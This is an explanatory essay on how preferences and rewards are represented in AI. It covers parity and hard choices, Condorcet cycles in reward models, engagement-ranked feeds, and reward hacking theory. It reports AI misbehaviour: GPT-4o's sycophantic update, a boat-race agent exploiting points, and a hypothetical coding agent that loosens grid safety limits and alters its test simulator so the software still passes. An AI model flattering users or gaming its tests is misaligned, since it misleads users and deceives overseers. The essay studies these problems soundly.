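Broome also argues that vagueness rules out real cases in which all three relations fail. He relies on a "collapsing principle": if it is false that music is better than law, but not false that law is better than music, then law is better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several counterexamples have weakened this argument, and *Incommensurability and Vagueness* offers a formal model that allows both vagueness and cases where all three relations fail. A simpler argument for vagueness is that everyone already accepts that some words are vague, so we can avoid adding a fourth relation.

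Chang objects that if hard choices were cases of vagueness, they would be too easy, because we could settle them by stipulating what our words mean. But vague questions can be serious. It may be indeterminate whether a patient on life support is still alive, and no doctor would toss a coin to decide. The dispute remains open, but both sides agree that a single scale makes these comparisons look more definite than they are.

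### Leaving the commitment to people

*Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) builds on Chang's account. Machine learning needs an objective function that reduces everything relevant to one number. Goodman argues that if some options are on a par, we should reject the reward hypothesis for choices between them, and that AI neither can nor should make those choices.

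The same problem affects machines that learn from what people do. If Alice picks pie over sorbet, an observer who assumes completeness will infer that she finds the pie at least as tasty, though she may think they are on a par. Assistance games, in which a machine serves a person's reward function without knowing what it is, usually assume that the person has one.

Goodman's main example is fairness in hiring. An employer might want a score of 70 per cent to mean the same thing for men and women. The employer might also want suitable men and suitable women to have the same average score, and likewise for unsuitable men and unsuitable women. Computer scientists have proved that all three conditions can hold only in special cases, such as when equal proportions of both groups are suitable. Goodman concludes that some definitions of fairness are on a par, and that people have to commit to one.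 But the proof shows only that an employer usually can't meet all three conditions. One definition might still be better for hiring and another for deciding who gets bail.

If parity exists, Goodman is right that a single objective function can't represent it, but a machine might still represent it in some other way. In *Human in the Loop!* (2024), Chang proposes that designers build machines to recognise hard choices and bring people in when they arise. She thinks a coin toss is permissible when options are incomparable or a word is vague, but never when options are on a par, because a person can then commit to one and so create a new reason for it. In *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Cheng reports Chang's example of a woman who could spend her life with Tom, Dick or Harry. By committing to Harry, she makes him the best partner for her, but she could also drift into living with him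 without committing. A machine might predict which man she would commit to, but its prediction wouldn't commit her to him.

A book recommender could easily follow this proposal by showing a reader two books and explaining how they differ. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project in which Chang and her colleagues are developing simplified systems of this kind. In recruitment, for instance, the system would flag two candidates as a hard choice, and the hiring committee would say which qualities matter most. The committee's answer would also guide the system's later decisions.

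In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), the interviewer asks why it matters if machines go wrong only in hard cases, where neither option is worse. Chang compares such a machine to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, city and spouse. The choices needn't be bad, but the child ends up living the parents' version of her life. This is a good reason to let people make their own choices, but it would apply even if a reward function could represent every value perfectly, so it doesn't tell us much about what reward functions can express.

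Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, points out that a self-driving car would be useless and dangerous if it handed every hard choice to its passenger. Wang thinks tossing a coin is reasonable when choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona.

People can sometimes make the hard choice in advance. Wang describes a study of how far donated livers should travel within the United States. Wider sharing gives the sickest patients a fairer chance wherever they live, but longer journeys can damage the organs. The researchers simulated hundreds of policies, identified those that could not be improved on one count without a loss on another, and left policymakers to choose among them. Once a policy is in place, an algorithm can rank the patients for each liver by a single score, which is useful here because people have already decided what should go into it.

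### Using several utility functions

Economists can represent incomplete preferences formally by using a set of utility functions instead of a single one. A person prefers A to B only if every function in the set gives A the higher expected utility. In 1962, Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without the completeness axiom. In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that preferences satisfying the other axioms, with a slightly stronger form of continuity, can always be represented by such a set.

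Suppose we score careers out of ten for money and fulfilment. Function u₁ weights money at 0.6 and fulfilment at 0.4, and u₂ reverses the weights. A small pay rise adds half a point to a career's money score.

| Career | Money | Fulfilment | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 8 | 4 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Law with the rise | 8.5 | 4 | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| Music | 4 | 8 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Banking | 9 | 1 | 5.8 | 4.2 |

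One function ranks law above music and the other ranks music above law, so neither is preferred. Both rank law with the pay rise above law without it, but they still rank it differently against music. The set therefore reproduces all the judgements in the small-improvement argument. If the rise were worth more than two points, both functions would rank law with the rise above music. If we average the functions instead, law and music both score 6 and law with the rise scores 6.25, so the small rise decides the choice and it is no longer hard.

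The set is still useful because both functions rank banking below law, so an agent following the rule would drop banking. Pareto optimisation, a common engineering method, would keep it, because the method discards an option only if another is at least as good on every score and better on at least one, and banking pays the most. Wang points out that, by this standard, preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake can both be optimal. The Pareto method in effect allows every possible weighting, including those that ignore fulfilment, whereas a narrower set of weights separates hard choices from easy ones.

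When the functions disagree, the rule doesn't determine what the agent should do. The agent could ask the person, leave things as they are, or pick at random. If it picks freely, it could swap the better-paid legal job for music, since neither is preferred, and later swap music for the legal job at its original, lower pay for the same reason. It would then have a job that both functions rank below the one it started with. To avoid this, the agent has to remember the options it has given up and refuse anything that every function ranks below one of them.

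We can represent Chang's idea of commitment by deleting u₁ when the person commits herself to fulfilment. Music then becomes the preferred career, and her later choices also follow u₂. The numbers would be the same if she had merely discovered that fulfilment mattered more to her, so the model can record a commitment but doesn't show whether she created the value or discovered it.

Wang suggests building such an agent from several reward models with slightly different weights and having it count one option as better only if every model ranks it higher. The proposal is conceptual, and Wang hasn't tested it. It can represent the preferences, but specifying them is still difficult because someone has to decide which weights are acceptable. If a weight of 0.4 is allowed for money, it is hard to say why 0.39 isn't, and moving the limit changes which choices count as hard.

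### Pooling people's preferences

Even if every person has a complete ranking, a group may not. Suppose a library asks three equally large groups of readers what its display table should hold:

- The first group prefers novels to histories and histories to poetry.
- The second prefers histories to poetry and poetry to novels.
- The third prefers poetry to novels and novels to histories.

Novels beat histories, histories beat poetry, and poetry beats novels, each by two to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in the eighteenth century.

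Now suppose we fit a reward model to the pooled votes with the Bradley–Terry formula. The difference between two rewards should equal the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of votes. For a majority of two to one this is about 0.693, so the model needs

r(novels) − r(histories) = 0.693

r(histories) − r(poetry) = 0.693

r(poetry) − r(novels) = 0.693

The left-hand sides add up to 0, because each reward is added once and subtracted once, but the right-hand sides add up to about 2.08. No rewards can therefore satisfy all three equations. If the library compares each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three displays the same reward and predicts a tie for every pair, even though no reader thinks the displays are equally good.

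The careers fail the same test. Suppose a person picks at random between law and music, and also between law with the pay rise and music, but chooses law with the pay rise over law without it 95 times in 100. The first two results require all three options to have equal rewards, but the third requires a gap of 2.94 between the two legal jobs.

Majority voting ranks every pair of displays, but the rankings aren't transitive. Requiring unanimity preserves transitivity but leaves all three displays unranked, as in the example with two utility functions. A recommender can often avoid the problem by learning a separate reward function for each group, but a library with one display table can't, because every group sees the same display.

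Reward models for chatbots add a further complication because they treat some different replies as the same. They turn each reply into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculate the reward from that list. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) study how the embedding affects cycles. They compare a reward model's error with that of an ideal predictor that knows the pooled probabilities exactly, and show that the extra error has two parts. The *embedding loss* comes from treating different replies as the same. The *agreement cost* arises when the preferences that remain after the embedding don't fit any single reward.

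In the library's case, a crude embedding might treat novels and poetry as one category. Novels win two-thirds of their comparisons with histories and poetry wins one-third, so the combined category wins half. This hides the cycle, the agreement cost is zero, and all the extra error is embedding loss. An embedding that separates the three displays has no embedding loss, but it reveals the cycle, and the same amount of error becomes agreement cost.

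Dong and colleagues prove that adding distinctions to an embedding while keeping the old ones never raises a lower bound on the embedding loss and never reduces a lower bound on the agreement cost. They tested this on artificial data, joke ratings, sushi rankings, and human judgements of chatbot conversations. With more dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, and they conclude that a richer representation can make a reward model worse.

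That conclusion needs a qualification, because if the richer embedding keeps all the old distinctions, every reward that was possible before is still possible, and the lowest achievable error can't go up. The agreement cost can rise by at most as much as the embedding loss falls. The minimum at an intermediate size must therefore come from how the experiments fitted the rewards or from restrictions on which rewards were allowed. The impossibility is more secure, because when pooled preferences form a cycle, neither more data nor a more detailed embedding will produce a single reward that fits them.

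## What people choose and what is good for them

A preference can be represented on a single scale and still be a poor guide to what is good for the person who has it. Suppose a reader picks a thriller most evenings but says in a survey that she would like to read more history. Her *revealed preference*, the one an observer would infer from her choices, is for thrillers. Her *stated preference* is for history. Her *informed preference* is what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and had thought about them. That might be history, or it might be thrillers if the histories on her list are dull.

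What is good for a person could differ from what she chooses. Butlin's *AI Alignment and Human Reward* lists three kinds of theory about what makes a life go well. Hedonists think it is pleasure, and desire theorists think it is getting what one wants. Objective-list theorists think that some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want them. Butlin also proposes testing any measure a machine might aim at by asking whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it.

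### Preferences and the reasons behind them

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are an inadequate representation of human values. In outline, their argument is:

1. A preference is only an ordering of two options. It records that one is better, but not why.
2. People work out their preferences from reasons and values. Many of these involve "thick" concepts such as beauty, humour and health, which describe a thing and evaluate it at the same time.
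3. To predict which new options a person would endorse, a machine therefore needs to know her reasons as well as her rankings.
4. Preferences also vary with context, change over time and respond to social pressure. People may stop wanting things that they have no chance of getting.
5. Expected utility theory explains how to pursue preferences, but not which preferences are worth pursuing.
6. Preferences are therefore evidence about what people value, and satisfying them shouldn't be a machine's ultimate aim.

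Suppose two readers both choose *Middlemarch* over a thriller, one because she enjoys George Eliot's wit and the other because he has to study it for an exam. This illustrates the first three steps, since their preferences are the same but they will need different recommendations after the exam. A defender of reward models can reply that more data would separate the two readers, because the student will stop choosing Victorian novels then. That seems right, so these steps mainly show that rankings are a slow and unreliable way to learn someone's reasons. Steps 4 and 5 are more damaging, because they would apply even to a machine that predicted every preference perfectly.

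The word "preference" also covers different judgements. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking people whether they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted short stories. Most might say yes but still think, once they consider the writers, that nobody should build one. People paid to compare chatbot replies usually judge how helpful or harmless a reply is, rather than which reply they would like to receive.

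Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade off one value against another. They would align a general-purpose assistant with the standards of a good assistant, which society would have to agree on, instead of with the user's preferences.

### Informed preferences and paternalism

The natural reply is that a better-informed preference is still a preference. If our reader avoids history because she wrongly thinks it is all dates and treaties, a machine can aim at what she would choose without that mistake. If she picks thrillers because she is tired after work, that is a good reason, and a full description of her preferences would include it.

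A machine that stops aiming at what people want has to follow somebody else's view of what is good for them, which raises a moral problem. A recommender that hid the thrillers a reader wanted and offered her Tolstoy would be presumptuous, even if she would have got more out of Tolstoy. Using the standards of a good assistant instead doesn't completely avoid the problem, because people have to choose those standards and will presumably choose the ones they prefer.

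Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept informed preferences as a partial solution. They think it works when a person changes her mind because she has learned something or thought harder. It doesn't help when two equally well-informed versions of the same person want different things, for instance before and after she takes up a new way of life. As for paternalism, their ideal assistant leaves hard choices to the user and doesn't try to optimise her life, though it may give her lasting values priority over a passing request.

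The reply is good, but it loses much of what made preferences attractive to engineers. A company can't record what a reader would click on if she were rested, well informed and thoughtful, so it has to rely on signals that may differ from those choices.

### What an engagement-ranked feed gives people

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) measured one such difference. In February 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by how likely a user was to engage with them, for example by replying or lingering for two minutes. Over two weeks that month, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and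 said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one.

Overall, people rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher than the recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much the ratings vary), but they rated its political choices 0.18 standard deviations lower. The people who wrote those political tweets came across as much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations, and the algorithm's selection left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed, so the algorithm was a success when measured by behaviour alone.

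These gaps between revealed and stated preferences are modest, and for tweets in general the two roughly agreed. Stated preferences also had a problem. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's tweets by their survey answers, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but largely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The trial was limited, with only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, but it suggests that people may ask for a feed that favours their own side.

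*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the gap. The study collected the feeds of 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter, in autumn 2024 and compared the values expressed in posts, such as caring or tradition, with each user's own ranking of 19 values. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation was 0.30 for posts from accounts the user followed, but −0.15 for what the algorithm promoted.

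Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well. Replies matched them much less well, and for Democrats ran slightly against them, probably because people often reply in order to argue. X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues haven't shown that this weighting causes the mismatch, but it is a plausible explanation. It also makes "revealed preference" look less like a fact about users, because what their behaviour reveals depends on which behaviour the designer counts.

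### Training on approval

Asking users whether they liked a result can go wrong, even if it seems safer than counting their arguments. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one case. On 25 April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The changes included a reward for responses that got a thumbs-up from users. The new model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

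The users who tried the update before launch had liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and decided to trust the users. It began withdrawing the update three days after launch. OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The thumbs-up reward probably wasn't the only cause. OpenAI believes that several changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

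Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how flattery affects users by asking 800 people to discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half got a model that affirmed what they had done about as often as leading commercial models do, and half got one that didn't. Those who got the flattering model rated themselves 25 per cent more "in the right" and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the model more and were keener to use it again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint of the same work, report that participants rated the flattering model's answers 9 per cent higher in quality.

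Nobody knows who was right in those 800 quarrels, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. Two further experiments with 1,605 people partly address this. Participants imagined themselves in disputes where online forum users had agreed that the person in their position was in the wrong. The effects were larger, at 43 to 62 per cent on feeling in the right and 21 to 28 per cent on willingness to make amends. Still, these are intentions after a single exchange, and some people who say they won't apologise will later do so.

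*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants in total, one of which lasted three weeks. By the end of those three weeks, people with a flattering chatbot were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and were less satisfied with their real social interactions. When people could choose between styles of response, most chose the flattering one because it made them feel understood, rather than because its advice was better. Users may also rate a chatbot lower simply for being objective. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), they rated an objective chatbot 0.7 to 0.8 points lower for respect, on a five-point scale, than three more agreeable ones.

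Feeling understood is a real good, and a defender of preferences can fairly say that users were getting something they valued. But a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation can't measure how the user will get on with her sister three weeks later. Approval does badly on Butlin's test here because a life with a lot of it could be lonelier than the life it replaced.

### Rewards that change

Flattery works partly by changing the person who gives the rating. Books and friendships also change people, often for the better. These changes create a problem for any reward function that assumes fixed preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual mathematical model to study this problem.

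The extended model adds a variable θ (theta) for the person's current state of mind, including her tastes, beliefs and moods. Each value of θ has its own reward function, R_θ. An action can change θ as well as the outside world, so the same event may get a high reward under her θ today and a low one under her θ next year.

In the main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. The original Bob gives this a reward of −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives each further showing +100. If each showing is scored by Bob's view at the time, the total reward is positive from the third showing onwards, and the best policy is to convert him.

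Adding θ to the description of the state doesn't help here, though a similar repair solved the librarian's problem. With θ included, the reward can depend on Bob's state of mind, but somebody still has to decide in which state of mind his verdict counts.

### By whose preferences?

Suppose a recommender picks four books for a reader, and each is either a thriller or a difficult modernist novel. At first she gives a thriller 3 points and a difficult novel −4. After one difficult novel her taste changes for good, and she gives difficult novels 6 and thrillers 1. Without the recommender she would read nothing, which scores 0, and her taste would stay the same. Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what the system should maximise, and they recommend different books:

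| Notion | Whose verdict counts | Best four books | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The reader at the time of each book | Difficult novels (14 points against 12) | Favours changing people when the change pays off later |
| Final reward | The reader at the end | Difficult novels (24 against 12) | Approves any conversion that leaves a satisfied convert |
| Initial reward | The reader at the start | Thrillers (12 against −16) | Locks in her first tastes |
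| Natural shifts | The reader as she would have developed without the system | Thrillers | Gives up on improving on that development, and can still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time | The reader at the time, if the system leaves her development unchanged | Thrillers | Often permits little beyond doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The reader at the time, one book at a time | Thrillers | Can still favour influence that pays at once, such as clickbait |
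| Privileged reward | Whichever version of her someone declares correct | Depends on the version | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every version she could become | Four thrillers, or three and a difficult novel | Often permits only doing nothing |

With real-time reward, the answer depends on how far ahead the system looks. Over three books, thrillers score 9 points and difficult novels 8, but over four, difficult novels score 14 and thrillers 12. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that a system that looks far enough ahead will change a person if the changed person would give higher rewards on average than the original person ever could. Looking less far ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem, because clickbait earns reward immediately and users lose faith in the recommendations only later.

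Initial reward can fail in a less obvious way than lock-in, even though it sounds respectful. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised, is the most cautious. Every version of the person must find the policy at least as good as doing nothing, and no other policy that passes this test may be better for one version without being worse for another. The original reader gives one difficult novel and three thrillers 5 points and the changed reader gives them 9, so they pass. The original reader gives two difficult novels −2 points, so they fail. But the result depends on what "doing nothing" means. If she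 would have read four thrillers without any help, the original reader's baseline is 12 points, and even one difficult novel fails.

The standard ways of training AI systems resemble the first few rows. Carroll and colleagues compare recommenders that maximise engagement over time to real-time reward, and chatbots trained on people's ratings to final reward, because people rate a reply after it has affected them. This helps explain the flattery case, since a chatbot rewarded only for the final rating can do as well by persuading the person as by helping her.

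The difficult novel has the same numerical pattern as the conspiracy theories, with a loss at first and then larger gains as the changed person judges them. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem welcome when the same numbers are given a different story. Most of us would still distinguish the two cases, because the reader can now follow and enjoy prose she used to find too hard, while Bob now believes things that are false. We might think differently if she had only learned to sneer at thrillers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences leave out reasons of this kind, and I find no row of the table that includes them.

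### Looking for a fixed reward underneath

We might avoid choosing between the two readers by finding something in her that stays the same while her tastes change. Butlin considers whether people have an innate reward function from which they learn everything else they value. Food and some kinds of social contact would earn reward directly, while people would have to learn to value books, sports and particular friendships.

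Some researchers think that making progress in learning is itself rewarding, which gives some grounds for optimism. If they are right, a life with high innate reward might include knowledge and skill as well as food and company. The difficult novel could then be better for our reader by the standard of her own innate reward.

It isn't clear that people have an innate reward function. Butlin notes that the brain seems to use several systems for learning what to value, and if these have different reward functions, people have no single reward function to find. Reinforcement learning may also be a poor model of human choice, in which case people may have no reward functions at all. And if an innate reward is just a signal inside the brain, electrical stimulation might maximise it in someone who had no friends and read no novels, and few people would consider that a good life.

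### Books that "changed my life"

Lehman met the same difficulty with Goodreads reviews. He told Filan that he tried ranking books by the percentage of reviews that said the book had changed the reader's life. Self-help books came out on top, including books by the motivational speaker Tony Robbins. Some of these may have changed people's lives, but Lehman suspects that others produce little more than excitement about a new idea.

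Filan replied that a book that has changed your life may well be a self-help book, but that any particular self-help book probably won't change your life. For example, if 8 per cent of a self-help book's reviewers and 1 per cent of a novel's say it changed their lives, the self-help book ranks far higher, even though 92 per cent of its reviewers don't say so. People who buy self-help are also often looking for a change already, so the ranking partly reflects who reads the book.

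Even a ranking without these biases would resemble final reward, because it relies on the judgment of people the book has already changed. Lehman worries that the easiest way for a recommender to produce life-changing experiences might be to steer everyone towards Ayn Rand, and that many would end up in what he considers a philosophical dead end. They could still sincerely report that her novels had changed their lives.

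He would rather give readers more say in advance. A system could describe how a book might affect someone, or let her say that she would love to appreciate *Ulysses* one day and ask what to read first. This makes the charge of paternalism much weaker, since the thriller reader has asked for the change herself and can stop whenever she likes. Carroll and colleagues' model cannot directly record such a request, because its reward functions score events and not the change from one reward function to another, though they suggest adding this.

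People can request in advance only the changes they can imagine wanting. The reader whose book sent her to medical school could not have requested that change, and she might have been alarmed to hear that a recommender was steering her toward a new career.

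## What happens when an imperfect reward is maximised

Even if some reward function expressed readers' long-term good exactly, a company would still have to train its book recommender on a proxy, such as ratings, that agrees with the ideal reward about most books but not all. A small disagreement may do no harm until training begins to favour whatever scores highest. Goodhart's law is the general form of this worry: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of universities that reject their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and raise their ratings.

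### A boat race and a medical algorithm

In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described an agent that had learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there indefinitely, catching fire and crashing into other boats. It never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

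Three years later, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers calculated that removing this disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

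The boat agent found its loophole by trial and error, but the medical algorithm did harm without any exploration, because hospitals took patients from the top of a list that ranked them by predicted cost rather than illness. Both faults were fairly easy to correct once people had noticed them, in the medical case, for instance, by predicting illness as well as cost. Designers would prefer to know in advance whether a proxy reward can go wrong.

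### Hackable pairs

Skalse and colleagues turned this into a precise question. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected returns of a policy π under two reward functions. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A change of policy can raise the return under one reward function while lowering it under another. If no change does this for a given pair of reward functions, the pair is unhackable, and a designer can use one as a proxy for the other without the risk that raising the proxy return will lower the other return.

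Suppose a recommender makes one suggestion each evening. It can suggest a thriller, a history or nothing, and the two rewards are these:

| | Thriller | History | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Proxy reward | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The proxy overrates thrillers, but both rewards rank history first, thrillers second and suggesting nothing last. If the recommender has to do the same thing every evening, it has only three policies, and both rewards rank them in that order.

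Another possible policy is to toss a coin each evening and suggest a history on heads and nothing on tails. This policy has an expected return of 1.5 under both rewards, whereas always suggesting a thriller has a true return of 1 and a proxy return of 2. Switching from the coin toss to thrillers therefore raises the proxy return and lowers the true one, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

The same argument applies to almost any two rewards. An agent that follows the best policy with probability p and the worst policy otherwise can get any expected return between theirs, depending on p. Always suggesting a thriller is as good as the mixture with p = 1/3 under the true reward and the mixture with p = 2/3 under the proxy. Any mixture between these, such as the coin toss, is therefore better than the thriller policy under the true reward but worse under the proxy. The conflict disappears only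 if every policy matches the same mixture under both rewards, in which case the two rewards rank all policies identically.

Skalse and colleagues prove the general result for environments with finitely many states and actions. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, two Markov rewards are unhackable only if they rank policies identically or one gives every policy the same return.

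### Why the theorem holds

The reason is that expected return is linear: it adds up the rewards, weighted by how often and how soon each state and action occurs. In the example, only two frequencies matter: the probability x of suggesting a thriller and the probability y of suggesting a history. The returns are

true return = x + 3y

proxy return = 2x + 3y

We can draw each policy as a point (x, y), and the possible policies fill a triangle. Policies with equal true returns lie on a straight line, and so do policies with equal proxy returns. The two sets of lines have different slopes, so from any point inside the triangle, a range of directions raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. For example, moving from (0.4, 0.3) to (0.6, 0.2) raises the proxy return from 1.7 to 1.8 and lowers the true return from 1.3 to 1.2.

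The slopes are exchange rates between histories and thrillers. A history is worth three thrillers under the true reward but only one and a half under the proxy, so giving up one history for two thrillers raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. The wedge closes only if the proxy's exchange rate exactly matches the true one. With more states and actions there are more exchange rates, and all of them have to match.

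Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies if we consider only policies whose returns are close to the best possible, or only nearly deterministic policies. This is because each set contains policies that can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

When the list of policies is finite, an imperfect proxy can be unhackable, meaning that it never reverses a true ranking. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms. A small change in the rooms' true values can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives each room 1 is unhackable. But if the kitchen is worth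 3, cleaning it alone is better than cleaning the other two, and the proxy ranks it lower.

### Narrow tasks and broad values

Skalse and colleagues conclude from these results that reward functions must encode broad human values or risk being hacked. Designers often hope to avoid encoding those values by rewarding an agent only for a narrow task, such as recommending thrillers a user will enjoy. Skalse and colleagues treat the narrow reward as a proxy for one that covers everything people care about, and the theorem implies that the pair will be hackable. Since encoding broad values may be intractably hard, they suggest that methods such as imitating people or training under constraints may be more promising. They would use learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then check the policy itself before anyone relies on it.

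The definition is very strict, though, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts every disagreement, however small. If the proxy gave thrillers 1.01 instead of 2, the pair would still be hackable, because swapping one history for 2.98 thrillers would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward, though only by 0.02.

The definition of hackability also counts disagreements between the proxy and true rewards that training is unlikely to find. An agent that stopped washing dishes and solved climate change would have a low proxy return and a high true one. This makes the two rewards a hackable pair, but nobody needs to worry about it. In the paper's words, "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking".

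Both of the recommender's rewards are highest when it always suggests a history, so maximising the proxy completely would do no harm. A policy whose proxy return is within 0.1 of the best has a true return within 0.2 of the best. The theorem shows that a harmful change of policy exists, but to know whether training will make that change, a designer has to know which policies score well on the proxy and how training moves between them.

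Experiments have had mixed results. Skalse and colleagues cite work by Alexander Pan and others, who built imperfect proxies for several environments and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. In some experiments the true reward rises with the proxy at first, then suddenly collapses. This is dangerous because the early success gives people a reason to trust the proxy.

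### Leaving something out

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell offered an explanation for this rise and fall in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the agent's reward includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources, so the agent can keep improving the rewarded ones by taking resources from the others.

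Suppose an app plans how a woman spends her ten free hours each week. She values reading and seeing friends, and her true utility is the sum of the base-2 logarithms of the hours she spends on each. Doubling the time spent on either adds 1 to her utility, and halving it subtracts 1. The app's reward counts only the reading.

| Hours reading | Hours with friends | Proxy reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
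| 2 | 8 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.32 | 4.64 |
| 8 | 2 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.31 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | 3.32 | −6.64 |

At first the app helps her, because she was reading less than she would have liked. Past five hours, each gain in the proxy leaves her worse off. The last step adds about 0.01 to the proxy by cutting her time with friends from six minutes a week to less than four seconds, and it lowers her utility by more than 6 units. A weak optimiser might never pursue such a small gain, but a strong one would.

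Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under certain conditions, optimising an incomplete reward for long enough drives the true utility down without limit. Skalse and colleagues point out that the result applies only where attributes have diminishing returns and become progressively harder to increase. In the example, the unlimited loss comes from the logarithm. With square roots instead, her utility would fall from 4.24 in the first row to 3.16 when she had no time for friends, so the loss would be limited. The size of the harm therefore depends on whether people can do without the omitted good. For friendship, many people would say that having almost none is much worse than having a little less.

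The model also assumes that nobody intervenes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can do better by updating the reward as the agent goes along. A reader who noticed at eight hours that she missed her friends could avoid most of the damage by adding them to the app's reward.

### How much information a safe reward needs

A reader can correct an app after it has gone too far, but some mistakes leave nobody able to correct them. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask when a very capable agent with a fixed reward would make such a mistake. They call an objective *consequentialist* if it scores outcomes and ignores how the agent brought them about. Such objectives are attractive because a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it.

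Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. It is rewarded when outages are few and the software passes regular tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. Outages fall, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. A designer who thought of these two tricks could easily forbid them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

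Their mathematical model has three steps. A designer, whose true reward gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1, supplies a proxy reward. The agent then learns how the environment works. Finally, it picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two kinds of ignorance:

- An agent that knows nothing acts more or less at random. An untrained humanoid robot, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but does little harm.
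- An agent that knows the environment perfectly but maximises an arbitrary reward may rearrange the world in pursuit of something that nobody wants.

They assume that the second is much worse than the first, and call a result catastrophic if its true value falls below a safety threshold between the two. On this account, a catastrophe requires a competent agent, because a clumsy one couldn't do enough damage.

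Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe proxy must contain about the true reward:

information in bits ≥ D / p

Here p is the average probability with which a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, for whichever outcome is easiest to bring about. D measures the gap between the safety threshold v and a value w, which is the average true result of maximising an arbitrary reward plus half its standard deviation:

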